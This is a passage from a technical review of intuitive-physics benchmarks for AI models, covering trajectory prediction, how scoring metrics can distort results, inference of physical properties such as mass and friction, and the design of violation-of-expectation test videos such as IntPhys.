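In a test with three-block towers, 100 people had ten seconds to click where each block would end up. They missed by an average of 54.5 pixels in an image 448 pixels wide, only slightly better than the 58.6 pixels without the first video. The study's own model, CoPhyNet, missed by 28.3 pixels.

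CoPhyNet beat people, but so did the simplest baseline, which assumes that no block moves. Its error was 32.8 pixels, better than people by a wide margin. About half of the towers stay up, and for these the baseline is almost exactly right. Most of CoPhyNet's lead over people can therefore be matched without modeling any physics.

Baselines also matter on the bouncing balls. With four balls, copying the paths from the first video gave an MSE of 2.69. An Interaction Network that never received that video had an MSE of 4.79, and CoPhyNet had 1.98. This suggests that information about the hidden properties helped more than a better simulator did without it. Melnik and colleagues think that requiring exact positions can test models more thoroughly than multiple-choice questions, though they doubt that every application needs such precision.

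### Video generators and unfamiliar conditions

A system can predict paths well by remembering similar ones. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested for this by training video generators from scratch on clips from a simple two-dimensional simulator. The clips showed a ball moving at constant speed, a ball thrown sideways and falling, or two balls colliding head-on. The simulated world was 10 units wide, and each clip had 32 frames, 0.1 seconds apart. The generator received the first three frames and produced the rest.

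The training clips used speeds from 1 to 4 units per second and ball radii from 0.7 to 1.5. The test clips for familiar conditions used new combinations from the same ranges. The test clips for unfamiliar conditions used speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, radii below 0.6 or above 1.5, or both.

To score a clip, software found the centre of each ball from the average position of its coloured pixels and calculated its velocity from the change between frames. The error was

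$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i - \hat{v}_t^i\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of balls and $T$ is the set of usable frames. The study left out frames in which part of a ball was out of view and, for collisions, all frames before the impact. It also ran the software on the true videos. The resulting errors, from 0.010 for constant speed to 0.021 for falling, are the lowest that any generator could be expected to reach.

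For a ball at constant speed, the best-trained large model had an error of 0.012 units per second in familiar conditions, almost at that minimum, and 0.427 in unfamiliar ones. If the larger error were always in the same direction, the ball would end the clip about 1.2 units out of place, an eighth of the width of the scene. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model's errors in unfamiliar conditions were 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips.

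The models seemed to copy the nearest training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model shown a slow ball sometimes made it reverse direction. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball turned it into a blue square. The models did much better on new speeds between those they had trained on, as long as the gap was small. Their weakness is therefore mainly in extrapolating beyond the range of the training data.

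Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, have since narrowed the gap using the same simulator. They averaged position errors over five tasks, including bouncing balls and balls that grow or shrink. An ordinary video generator's error rose from 0.069 in familiar conditions to 0.369 in unfamiliar ones, while their own model's error rose only from 0.044 to 0.057.

Their model turns each of the three opening frames into a set of coordinates and calculates their velocity and acceleration. A neural network then learns only how the acceleration changes. For a ball that moves at constant speed or falls freely, the acceleration doesn't change, so extrapolating these cases is nearly built in. The gap between conditions was 0.013 for this model and 0.168 for a version without the built-in step. This shows that a model can extrapolate from pixels if its design includes some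 basic kinematics, but not that an ordinary generator would learn to do so from more video. The largest remaining gap was on collisions, where acceleration changes abruptly.

Another explanation for the failures is that generators represent the motion but don't use that information properly. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) looked for the falling balls' starting position and velocity in the internal states of three pretrained generators. A linear readout recovered the position almost perfectly. For velocity, the $R^2$ (the share of variation the readout explained) was 0.88 for one model and at least 0.99 for the other two. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the clip itself shows the starting velocity, and a model can represent that velocity without representing the law that determines where the ball goes next.

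Testers can give a model numbers instead of video frames, so that its failures can't come from misreading the video. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) did this with its own version of the falling and colliding balls, training on one range of speeds and testing on a higher one.

### One flaw, several scores

Suppose a ball is dropped from rest with no air resistance, and a model predicts the fall correctly except that the model's gravity is 10% too weak. The missing acceleration is 0.981 m/s², so after t seconds the predicted position is off by ½ × 0.981 × t² metres. The table shows the resulting scores.

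| Measure | Test lasts 0.5 s | Test lasts 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true position at the end | 0.12 m | 0.49 m |
| Average distance over the whole fall | 0.04 m | 0.16 m |
| Mean squared error over the whole fall | 0.003 m² | 0.048 m² |
| Velocity error at the end | 0.49 m/s | 0.98 m/s |
| Final error as a share of the distance fallen | 10% | 10% |

Doubling the length of the test multiplies the final distance by four and the MSE by sixteen, although the model hasn't changed. Only the value in the last row is unchanged. Dividing by the distance travelled works well here because the error is a constant proportion of the motion, but it is less helpful when errors come from a collision.

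### Why errors grow after a collision

A small error grows smoothly in free fall, but a collision can multiply it at once. For example, a small ball might bounce off a fixed round bumper, with their centres 10 cm apart at contact. If the ball is 1 mm off a head-on line, it hits a slightly tilted part of the surface and leaves at an angle about 1.1° different. One metre later, it is about 2 cm from where it should be, twenty times the original error. If it then hits another bumper of the same size, the error grows at least twentyfold again, to 40 cm or more. The ball may then miss a third bumper altogether.

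Timing errors also cause lasting position errors. If a model makes a ball moving at 3 m/s bounce straight back one frame late, at 30 frames per second, the ball stays 20 cm out of place from then on.

*Motion Without State* (2026) tested this with generated videos of a ball bouncing off a series of deflectors. The study fitted a contact law to each model's single bounces and used it to predict the ball's direction after three deflectors. The fitted law improved the predictions for only one of the six models that allowed such a fit. Even a law fitted directly to the three-deflector clips left errors of 15° to 74°. The usual build-up of errors from bounce to bounce can't explain this, since the fitted law should have followed each model's own behaviour. The models don't seem to carry the result of one bounce consistently into the next.

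The simplest way to handle collisions is to score the frames before and after the impact separately. In the study by Li, Liu and colleagues, the ordinary generator's position error on unfamiliar collisions was 0.191 over the whole clip but 0.333 after the impact. *IMPACT* (2026) scores collision events separately from the average errors in position and velocity. In video without event labels, *PhysRVG* (2026) finds collisions by looking for sharp jumps in an object's acceleration.

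Testers can also estimate how much of the error is unavoidable by rerunning the true simulator many times, shifting the starting positions by about as much as a careful viewer might misjudge them. If the true paths separate by 30 cm after the second bounce, a model with a 30 cm error at that point may be doing as well as possible.

### Units, frame rate and horizon

The studies above mostly report an error with a similar name, but the numbers have little in common.

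| Study | What the system receives | How far it predicts | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction Networks | True states | 1 millisecond | MSE of velocity |
| Visual Interaction Networks | 6 frames | Up to 50 steps | Distance as a share of frame width |
| CoPhy | A 6-second video and a new first frame | 6 seconds | MSE of position |
| Kang and colleagues | 3 frames | 29 frames (2.9 seconds) | Velocity error in simulator units |

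Changing metres to centimetres multiplies an MSE by 10,000. Pixel errors depend on the resolution, so a 10-pixel error is serious in a frame 32 pixels wide and minor in one 448 pixels wide. The original papers sometimes get their units wrong. Watters and colleagues labelled their 50-step errors as percentages, but the average of about 7.5% given in their text only makes sense if the numbers are fractions.

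The frame rate affects any measure that involves time. If a tester treats a clip made for 24 frames per second as one made for 30, every measured speed will be 25% too high and every acceleration 56% too high. Generated video is especially hard to measure because it often has no definite scale or frame rate. Gravity that is 10% too weak looks the same as a correct fall played about 5% too slowly.

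*Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing two balls in the same clip. A ball dropped from four times the height should take twice as long to land, whatever the scale, frame rate or strength of gravity. Most of the generators still failed this test. *Motion Without State* also finds that a generator's inputs, such as its prompt, strongly affect the pace of the motion, and recommends neutral prompts and tempo-adjusted measures.

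A claim about how well a model predicts unfamiliar conditions also needs to state the training and test ranges. Kang and colleagues left a gap between their fastest training speed, 4, and their next test speed, 4.5. In *ExPhy* (2026), a set of 24,000 simulated scenes with three to eight objects, the unfamiliar speeds along each axis begin at 3, where the training speeds end. A model could appear to extrapolate better on one benchmark only because the test conditions are closer to its training data.

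## Inferring physical properties

In CoPhy, hidden properties such as mass mattered only because they changed where the blocks landed. In property inference they are the answer.

Two objects that look identical can differ in hidden properties such as mass. Appearance still gives clues, since a metal block is probably heavier than a foam one of the same size. Xiang and colleagues find that systems for estimating mass typically combine clues like these and work better in narrow domains, such as photographs of food, than in general. These clues depend on knowledge of what things usually weigh, so a test of whether a system can learn from motion has to ensure that appearance alone doesn't give the answer.

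### What a video can determine

The equations of motion show which properties a clip determines. Take a block of mass $m$ sliding down a slope at angle $\theta$. Gravity pulls it along the slope with a force of $mg\sin\theta$, and friction holds it back with $\mu mg\cos\theta$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Dividing the net force by the mass gives the acceleration:

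$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$$

When a block slides down a slope, its mass cancels out of the equation for its acceleration. On a 30° slope with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a block accelerates at about 3.2 m/s² whether its mass is 100 grams or 100 kilograms. A video clip of the slide is therefore enough to work out the friction coefficient but contains no information about the mass.

Even the friction estimate is less precise than the measured acceleration it is based on. In this example, a 10% error in the acceleration shifts the estimate by about 0.04, almost a fifth of the true value. If the block doesn't slide, the clip shows only that the coefficient of static friction is at least $\tan\theta$, or 0.58 on this slope.

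Collisions do reveal something about mass. When a ball hits a second ball at rest head-on, the second gains the momentum that the first loses, so

$$\frac{m_1}{m_2} = \frac{v_2'}{v_1 - v_1'}$$

If the first ball slows from 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s and the second leaves at 2.5 m/s, the ratio of their masses is 2.5/1.5, so the first ball is 1.67 times as heavy. But balls of 167 and 100 grams would move exactly like balls of 1.67 and 1 kilograms, so the clip can show the ratio of the masses but not either mass.

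| Event | What the clip determines | What the tester must also know |
|---|---|---|
| Block slides down a slope | Friction: $\mu = \tan\theta - a/(g\cos\theta)$ | Slope angle, real-world scale |
| Ball hits another at rest | Mass ratio: $v_2'/(v_1 - v_1')$ | Nothing |
| Ball drops from height $H$ and bounces to $h$ | Elasticity: $\sqrt{h/H}$ | Nothing |
| Object stretches a spring by $X$ | Mass: $kX/g$ | Spring stiffness $k$, real-world scale |
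| Object sinks in water, ignoring drag | Density: $d_w g/(g - a)$ | Density of water $d_w$, real-world scale |

A video gives distances only in pixels, so the real scale is often unknown. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *QuantiPhy* that one known real quantity is enough to convert the rest if the camera is fixed and the motion stays at the same distance from it. For example, if a 4-metre car spans 200 pixels, each pixel is 2 cm. If the car moves 15 pixels per frame at 30 frames per second, its speed is 9 m/s. A known speed or acceleration works as well as a known length, so a ball in free fall can also provide the scale.

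In some clips, the motion also depends on two hidden properties at once. If a 10-newton push accelerates a block across a level floor at about 3 m/s², the block could have a mass of 2 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.2, or a mass of 2.5 kg and a coefficient of 0.1. If the clip continues after the push ends, the rate at which the block slows gives its friction coefficient, and its acceleration during the push then gives its mass. Duan and colleagues repeat an earlier study's warning that nobody can determine exact values of mass and friction together, which is therefore too strong as a general rule.

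A tester can check whether motion reveals a property by changing only that property in a simulator and measuring how much the motion changes. If doubling the mass changes the motion by no more than the tracking error, a model's mass score on those clips reflects guessing.

### Galileo and Physics 101

*Galileo* (Wu, Yildirim and colleagues, 2015) used 150 videos of real objects on a ramp tilted at 10° or 20°. Some objects stayed put, while others slid and hit a cardboard box, a piece of foam or nothing. The system tracked the objects' velocities and searched for the masses and friction coefficients that made a physics engine reproduce those velocities. It ran this search 16 times per video and kept the best fit.

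Such a search always returns a mass, even for a clip in which the object hits nothing. By the slope equation, that clip contains no information about mass, so the estimate can only reflect the system's starting assumptions.

The study's published mass scores measure how well a network trained on the fitted values predicts an object's mass from a picture. They don't directly measure how well the fitting recovered mass from motion. Wu and colleagues trained a small image network on the fitted values and tested it on pictures of objects it had not seen, one for each material. On a logarithmic scale, the network's mean squared error was 0.052, compared with 0.081 for a baseline that always gave the average mass and 0.042 for the same network trained on the true masses.

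A year later, *Physics 101* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2016) added three more scenarios, in which objects hang from a spring, fall onto one of five surfaces or drop into liquid. Its 4,352 trials used 101 objects made of 15 materials. Each trial produced three colour videos and a depth video, for a total of 17,408 clips.

The new scenarios reveal properties that the ramp does not. For instance, a spring of known stiffness gives an object's mass in kilograms, and sinking gives its density. The falls also show that elasticity depends on both materials in a collision, since the same ball bounces differently on glass and on a woollen rug. A benchmark that lists one elasticity per ball therefore has to use the same floor throughout.

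*Physics 101* also illustrates how to separate training data from test data. Splitting the data by frame puts almost identical pictures in both sets. Splitting by trial fixes that, but the same objects still appear in both sets, so a system can remember their weights. Only a split by object tests whether the system can handle objects it hasn't seen.

### Physion++

*Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tests property inference indirectly. As in Physion, the system predicts whether a red object will touch a yellow one, but the answer now depends on mass, friction, elasticity or deformability. In one of the nine scenarios, a domino first topples into another, which reveals something about their relative masses. A curtain then covers the scene while the software sets the dominoes up again, and the system has to predict the result of a new fall.

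The clips come in pairs. In each pair, the prediction phases start from the same frame but end differently because the hidden property differs. A system that ignores the property and gives the same answer to both clips scores exactly 50%, so static cues such as the height of a tower can't raise its score.

The study tested each system with and without the opening evidence about the property, and also with the ending visible. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 768 clips. MCVD is a pixel predictor, and SlotFormer predicts how a set of learned object features will change. DPI-Net is the particle model from the Physion study, and it again takes true positions as input instead of video.

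| System | Without the evidence | With the evidence | With the ending visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCVD | 54.3 | 54.3 | 59.9 |
| SlotFormer | 56.2 | 56.7 | 65.1 |
| DPI-Net | 57.5 | 60.2 | 92.2 |

The evidence made almost no difference to the systems that start from video, which Tung and colleagues take to mean that these systems don't infer hidden properties. The last column makes that conclusion less secure, because even after seeing whether the objects touched, the video systems were right less than two-thirds of the time. Their readouts could barely detect contact. Those readouts were trained on only 192 labelled clips per property, while Physion provided 1,000 per scenario. So a system might have registered the mass and still failed this test.

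DPI-Net's gain came mostly from the mass clips, where the evidence raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 75.9%. The study suggests that DPI-Net may have learned to infer mass. But it also says that DPI-Net receives the objects' hidden properties as input, in which case it would not need to infer them.

People were right only about 60% of the time, so they are a weak standard for judging models. The average answers of two halves of the participants correlated at only 0.37, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1 for a model's correlation with people. The best model reached 0.12.

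### Asking language models for quantities

Multimodal language models can answer with a number. QuantiPhy has 3,355 questions about 569 short clips. Each question gives one real-world quantity, such as the length of a car, and asks for the size, speed or acceleration of something in the clip. Unlike mass, these quantities aren't hidden, and the answer can be worked out from the clip and the supplied quantity. On QuantiPhy's own score, which gives partial credit for near misses, people averaged 55.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 53.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.6%.

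Li and colleagues then ran two checks on 161 of the questions. The first removed the video. GPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1% to 39.0%, so it kept more than two-thirds of its score. The older GPT-5's score rose from 34.2% to 50.8%.

The other check kept the video but multiplied the supplied quantity by a factor between 0.001 and 700. A system that was really measuring from the video would multiply its answer by the same factor. GPT-5.1's score fell to 15.4%. Li and colleagues report that even the strongest model lost 70% of its score, but their results include smaller falls, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60.9% to 29.9%. The check is also a little unfair, because a system that is shown an ordinary car and told it is 2.8 kilometres long might reasonably treat the figure as a typing error. Using only the factors 0.2 and 5, which the study also included, would be a better test.

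*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) has 410 questions about 200 videos, and the system can run code and search the web for quantities that a video can't show. A typical question is about the kinetic energy of a moving hand. The system estimates the hand's speed from the video and looks up a typical hand mass online. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest answer score of the six models, 50.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 44.4%.

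On TriPhysBench, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.0% on the questions that state the observations and require a look-up, but 42.7% on those built around measurements from the video. The two groups use different videos and question types, so the gap can't be attributed to measurement alone. A TriPhysBench score reflects a mixture of looking, searching and calculating, and is weak evidence of whether a system can infer mass from motion.

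The reference answers can also be inaccurate. Sun and colleagues accepted measured quantities with tolerances of up to 25%, and kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a reference speed that is 25% too high makes the reference energy 56% too high. A system that measured the speed perfectly would then give an energy 36% below the reference, and the benchmark gives no credit for a single-number answer that is more than 30% off.

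### How the measure changes the result

For a numerical property, $R^2$ compares a system's squared errors with those of always guessing the average of the true values, $\bar{x}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2}{\sum_i(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

R² is 1 for a perfect system, 0 for one that always guesses the average, and negative for one that does worse than that. Some papers use R² to mean the squared correlation, which can give a very different value.

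Relative error is the error divided by the true value, $\delta = |\hat{x} - x|/|x|$, so it doesn't depend on units. QuantiPhy converts it to mean relative accuracy, the share of ten tolerances (5%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%) that the answer meets. TriPhysBench is much stricter on single-number answers. It gives full credit for a relative error of up to 2%, $e^{-8(\delta - 0.02)}$ for one between 2% and 30%, and no credit above 30%. An answer that is 25% off scores 70% under QuantiPhy's rule and 16% under TriPhysBench's.

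To see how much the choice of metric matters, suppose five blocks have friction coefficients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. One system always answers half the true value, another always answers 0.3, and a third always overestimates by 0.05. For class accuracy, a block counts as rough if its coefficient is 0.25 or more.

| Measure | Half the true value | Always 0.3 | Always 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
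| Correlation | 1 | Undefined | 1 |
| $R^2$ | −0.38 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0275 | 0.0200 | 0.0025 |
| Average relative error | 50% | 63% | 23% |
| Class accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| QuantiPhy score | 40% | 52% | 70% |
| TriPhysBench score | 0% | 23% | 29% |

The system that predicts half the true value for every block ranks the blocks perfectly, but by most of the other measures it is no better than one that ignores the video. Which system is more useful depends on the task. A robot choosing the less slippery of two floors needs only the ranking, while one deciding how hard to brake needs the friction coefficient itself.

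The constant answer scores 52% on QuantiPhy's scale here, so a paper that uses this scale should also report what the best constant guess would score. The scale favours low guesses, since half the true value scores 40% and twice the true value scores 0%. QuantiPhy leaves out any question for which a system fails to give a number in five attempts, so papers should report the number of failures with the score.

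A badly chosen baseline can also make a squared error look better than it is. In the Galileo study, the network's mass estimates had a squared error of 0.052 and a correlation of 0.44 with the true masses. If both measures use the same scale, that correlation means the error is at least 81% of the error from the best constant guess, which would therefore be about 0.064 at most. The study's constant baseline had an error of 0.081, perhaps because it averaged the masses before taking logarithms. The network's error would then be at most 19% lower than that of the best constant guess, compared with 36% lower than that of the study's baseline.

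Tolerance bands can give nearly identical answers very different scores. For one TriPhysBench question, the reference answer is a range from 8.54 to 12.26 millijoules. An answer of 12.26 gets full marks and 12.27 gets half.

### Ways of getting the answer out

*Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for inferring the elasticity of a bouncing ball, the viscosity of a poured liquid and the friction on a sliding object from the same clips. One method tracked the motion and applied the relevant physical law, which is close to fitting a simulator. The researchers gave this method some help, including outlines that they corrected by hand in the real videos. Another method trained a readout on a frozen model's features, using 10,000 simulated clips per property, and a third asked language models about the property.

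The table shows results on 100 real clips per property. In each cell, the first number is the AUC for deciding which of two clips has the higher value, and the second is the correlation between estimated and true values.

| Property | Tracking and physical law | Readout on V-JEPA 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 1.00 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.37 | 0.47 / 0.24 |
| Viscosity | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 0.60 |
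| Friction | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.48 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.12 |

Comparing a physical property between two clips is easier than estimating its value. The readout ranked the bouncing balls by elasticity almost perfectly, but its estimates of their elasticity were poor.

Asking a system direct questions requires no training, but it lets the system answer from general knowledge. Gemini's AUC for viscosity was 0.95 on real liquids, which included coffee and maple syrup, but 0.48 and 0.69 on two sets of simulated liquids. Zhan and colleagues think that the language models recognise the material instead of using its motion. This seems right, because anyone who knows that syrup is thick can pass the test on real liquids from a single frame.

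The wording of the question is another weak point. The study's step-by-step instructions for elasticity were to report the ratio of the bounce height to the drop height, without taking the square root. A ball that rebounds to 49% of its drop height has an elasticity of 0.7, but a model that followed the instructions would answer 0.49. This mistake would barely affect correlation or AUC, but it would lower a score based on a tolerance band. The study also chose its prompts using only 20 clips per test set, so few that a correlation of 0.4 can easily arise by chance.

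A readout's performance depends heavily on its training clips. The V-JEPA 2 readout for friction, trained on simulated videos, did no better than guessing on real ones. The study attributes this to the loss of visual references, such as the grid on the simulated floor, and to the difficulty of judging motion in perspective. The range of values probably mattered too, because the simulated friction coefficients stayed below 0.2 and the real ones went up to 0.54. After further training on real clips of different objects and surfaces, the readout's AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.87 and its correlation from 0.21 to 0.73.

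Fitting a simulator, or applying the physical law directly, is the best choice when the physics is simple and the tracking is good. It gives an answer in real units, and it can also show when a clip doesn't determine the property, provided the tester keeps all the fits. Galileo kept only the best of its 16 runs per video. If the other runs fit almost as well with very different masses, the spread of those masses is the result to report.

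## Building videos of impossible events

A test of violation-of-expectation (VoE) detection needs videos of things that can't happen, such as a ball passing through a brick. Each video should be impossible in exactly one way, because any other oddity could let a system pass for reasons unrelated to physics. Psychologists who study infants faced this problem in the 1980s, and the machine benchmarks use many of their solutions.

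### The infant method

Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, trace the method to a 1985 experiment with babies of five and a half months. Each baby first watched a flat screen swing through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, repeatedly until it lost interest. The researchers then put a box in the screen's path and showed two events. In the possible event, the screen hid the box and stopped when it reached the box, at 120°. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180° as if the box weren't there. The babies looked significantly longer at the impossible event.

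The natural explanation is that the babies knew the hidden box still existed and expected it to stop the screen. A preference for novelty can't explain the result, because the impossible event repeated the movement that had already bored them. But babies might prefer a familiar movement, or a longer one. Control experiments tested this by moving the box out of the screen's path or taking it away. The screen moved exactly as before, but the babies' preference disappeared.

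Psychologists disagree about why infants look longer at impossible events. Some think the extra looking shows a broken expectation, while others attribute particular results to simpler causes, such as familiarity or an eye-catching feature of the scene. Margoni and colleagues, including Baillargeon, who also ran the 1985 experiment, favour the first explanation and acknowledge that their review isn't neutral. They use "surprise" to mean only that an infant has detected a violation, since babies in these studies rarely look surprised and more often go still and serious. They also accept that longer looking proves little without controls.

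An experiment with toy rabbits is good evidence for their view. A tall rabbit moved behind a screen with a window in its upper half but did not appear in the window. Babies looked longer at this than at a short rabbit making the same trip. Other babies were first shown two rabbits, one on each side of the screen. They looked equally long at both events, presumably because they had worked out that a different rabbit was moving on each side. Both groups saw the same test events, so an eye-catching feature of those events can't explain why only the first group looked longer at the tall rabbit.

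The rabbits also illustrate a weakness of machine tests. Many "impossible" events are impossible only if nothing unseen interferes. For example, if a ball changes colour behind a screen, someone may have swapped it. A system that allows for this explanation may show less surprise and so score lower.

Infants can also be surprised by possible events. Babies of seven and a half months looked longer at a box that stayed balanced on the middle third of its base, apparently because they believed that a box needs more support. The infant method therefore measures what a baby expects, whether or not the expectation is correct.

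### Making the videos

A machine test takes six steps.

1. Choose one principle, such as object permanence, and an event that breaks it, such as an object vanishing.
2. Make a possible video, usually in a game engine.
3. Make an impossible video that differs only in the event.
4. Make two more videos in which the same endings swap roles, to complete a scene set of four.
5. Repeat with new shapes, textures, camera positions and levels of difficulty.
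6. Have people judge the videos, and check whether a system with no physics can pass.

There are two common ways to do step 3. The original IntPhys joins the beginning of one possible video to the end of another (Riochet, Ynocente Castro et al., 2018, *IntPhys 2019*). IntPhys 2 instead changes the scene inside the game engine, which avoids the false clues that joining can create (Su, LeGris et al., 2025, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*).

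Any training videos supplied with a benchmark should show only possible events. As Melnik and colleagues explain, a model trained on impossible videos might learn to recognise them by some statistical quirk unrelated to physics. IntPhys comes with 15,000 training videos, all possible. They include every object and texture in the test, so a trained model's surprise at a test video should not come from an unfamiliar object.

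### Why a scene set has four videos

The four clips of the ball and brick in IntPhys 2 follow a design from the original IntPhys that stops a system from passing just by finding one kind of ending more surprising. In the original example, a scene begins with one or two objects, a screen rises to hide them, and then it falls to reveal one or two objects. Combining both beginnings with both endings gives two possible videos and two impossible ones. The same design works for the ball and brick if a cloth rises to hide the point of impact before the ball arrives, and stays up until the end.

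| Opening | Ball comes out on the far side | Ball comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Empty path | Possible | Impossible |
| Brick on the path | Impossible | Possible |

A system that judges only by the opening or only by the ending will be right about two of the four videos. The correct answer depends on both together, so the system has to remember the brick while the cloth hides it.

The cloth is needed because without it, some frames would appear only in impossible videos, such as a frame with the ball inside the brick or one with the ball beyond a brick that is still standing. A system could learn to spot such frames without following the event. With the cloth up, every frame of an impossible video could also come from a possible one.

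The design balances clues in the opening and the ending, but not at the join between them. If a designer makes impossible videos by joining two recordings and leaves the possible videos whole, only the impossible ones contain a join.

Each scene set yields two matched pairs, so the 1,416 videos of IntPhys 2 make 708 pairs. Other kinds of test also use pairs. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) uses questions from the MVP benchmark, in which two similar videos have the same question but opposite answers.

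### Making the test harder

IntPhys varies its difficulty through three factors. The violation happens in plain view or behind a screen, the scene has one, two or three objects, and the objects stay still or move in one of two ways. Combining these gives 18 scenarios for each principle.

In the more complicated kind of motion, the impossible videos contain two violations that cancel out. An object may vanish behind one screen and reappear behind the next, leaving the same number of objects at the start and end. A system that compares only the first and last frames will miss both violations. The results give little support to Riochet and colleagues' suspicion that people make the same mistake. On hidden violations of permanence, people were wrong 29% of the time with one violation and 30% with two.

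### The main sets

Several groups have built sets along these lines:

- Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019) made one to test ADEPT, their object-based simulator.
- Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) made Physical Concepts at the AI company DeepMind.
- Weihs, Yuile and colleagues (2022) made InfLevel, which includes videos filmed in a laboratory.
- Dai, Wang and colleagues (2023) made X-VoE.
- Jassim, Holubar and colleagues (2024) made GRASP.
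- Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, introduced IntPhys-X.

| Set | Principles tested | Rendered or filmed | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys (2018) | Permanence, shape constancy, continuity | Rendered | Fixed camera; half of the violations are in plain view |
| ADEPT's set (2019) | Permanence, continuity, solidity | Rendered | Scenes modelled on infant experiments |
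| Physical Concepts (2022) | Permanence, constancy, continuity, solidity, inertia | Rendered | Separate test videos for each principle |
| InfLevel-Lab (2022) | Continuity, solidity, gravity | Filmed | 2,748 matched pairs; long periods out of view |
| X-VoE (2023) | Permanence, continuity, collision, blocking | Rendered | Some events make sense only if the viewer infers a hidden cause |
| GRASP (2024) | Eight, including support, inertia and collision | Rendered | Made for multimodal language models |
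| IntPhys 2 (2025) | Permanence, immutability, continuity, solidity | Rendered | 1,416 videos; fixed and moving cameras; the key moment is always hidden |
| IntPhys-X (2026) | Links between what an event looks like and how it sounds | Both | 35,000 questions that need sound as well as sight |

Continuity means that objects move along unbroken paths, and immutability that they keep their shape and appearance.

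When choosing a set of videos, the physical principles it tests matter more than its size. IntPhys, for instance, has no test of solidity or gravity, so a perfect score doesn't show whether a system expects unsupported objects to fall. Esmati and colleagues consider InfLevel harder than IntPhys because its events last longer and its scenes are more cluttered.

Sources disagree on the size of IntPhys. Riochet and colleagues describe 3,600 test videos per principle, or 10,800 in all, but *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020) counts 12,960. The smaller development set, meant for choosing settings, has 360 videos per principle according to Riochet and colleagues, but 360 in total according to *IntPhys Baselines*, the code page for their paper. Papers report results on both sets, so an IntPhys score needs to come with the name of the set and the number of videos.

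### IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues thought the rising walls that hide objects in IntPhys looked artificial and made the test harder for people. IntPhys 2 hides objects in more natural ways. In some scenes the camera looks into a box, turns away and comes back, or moves behind a barrier and returns. In others the camera stays still while a hot-air balloon, a turning cup or a rising sheet of fabric blocks the view. Objects also stay out of view for longer than in earlier sets, so the test depends more on short-term memory.

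The benchmark has three splits:

- The *debug set* has 60 videos of five simple scenes, for checking that a model and its settings work.
- The *main set* has 1,012 videos of 253 scenes and comes in easy, medium and hard versions. The easy scenes have plain shapes in bright colours, while the hard ones have realistic objects against busy backgrounds.
- The *held-out set* has 344 videos of 86 scenes, all with moving cameras and with added distractions.

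Anyone can download the videos in the held-out set, but Bordes and colleagues keep the answers secret, and testers submit their results to an online leaderboard. The secrecy prevents models from seeing the answers during training. Unless the leaderboard limits attempts, a tester can still submit many times and keep the best result.

Bordes and colleagues deliberately kept the benchmark small, partly because thousands of near-copies of one scene would add little variety. The small size makes scores less precise. Villar-Corrales and colleagues calculate that random guessing on the 506 pairs of the main set will usually score between about 46% and 54%. For a single principle the range is about 41% to 59%, so a score of 57% on permanence alone is weak evidence that a model does better than guessing.

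### Adding sound

IntPhys-X applies the same logic to sound. It starts with two clips that differ in one respect, such as two drumbeats versus three. Swapping their soundtracks produces two more clips, in which the video and soundtrack disagree. Each video and each soundtrack then appears in one matching clip and one mismatched clip, so neither is enough by itself to tell whether a clip matches.

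In each trial, the system gets either a silent video and two sounds or a sound and two silent videos, and must pick the one that matches, so chance is 50%. Five scenarios test whether it can match the number of impacts, their timing, and an object's size, material and position. The first four use both computer-made and real recordings, while the position scenario uses only computer-made ones.

In three harder scenarios, the system first has to learn which sound goes with which action. In one, a ball is under one of three cups, and the system hears a series of sounds that stand for swaps between the cups. It then has to choose the video that shows where the ball ends up. Because the order of the swaps matters, the system has to follow every one. Villar-Corrales and colleagues acknowledge that the other two scenarios have shortcuts. For instance, in a game with characters hopping left and right,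 counting the hops in each direction is enough.

IntPhys-X is a looser test of physics than IntPhys. A large drum with a high-pitched sound is unusual but not impossible, and the link between a swap and its sound is arbitrary. The scores reflect how well a system combines sight and sound more than whether it knows that objects are solid.

### How well people do

For IntPhys, Riochet and colleagues recruited 540 people online. Each person saw eight possible videos as practice, then rated 40 test videos from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). Two people rated each video. The table shows how often participants were wrong.

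| Principle | Violation in view | Violation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 18% | 30% |
| Shape constancy | 22% | 30% |
| Continuity | 28% | 47% |

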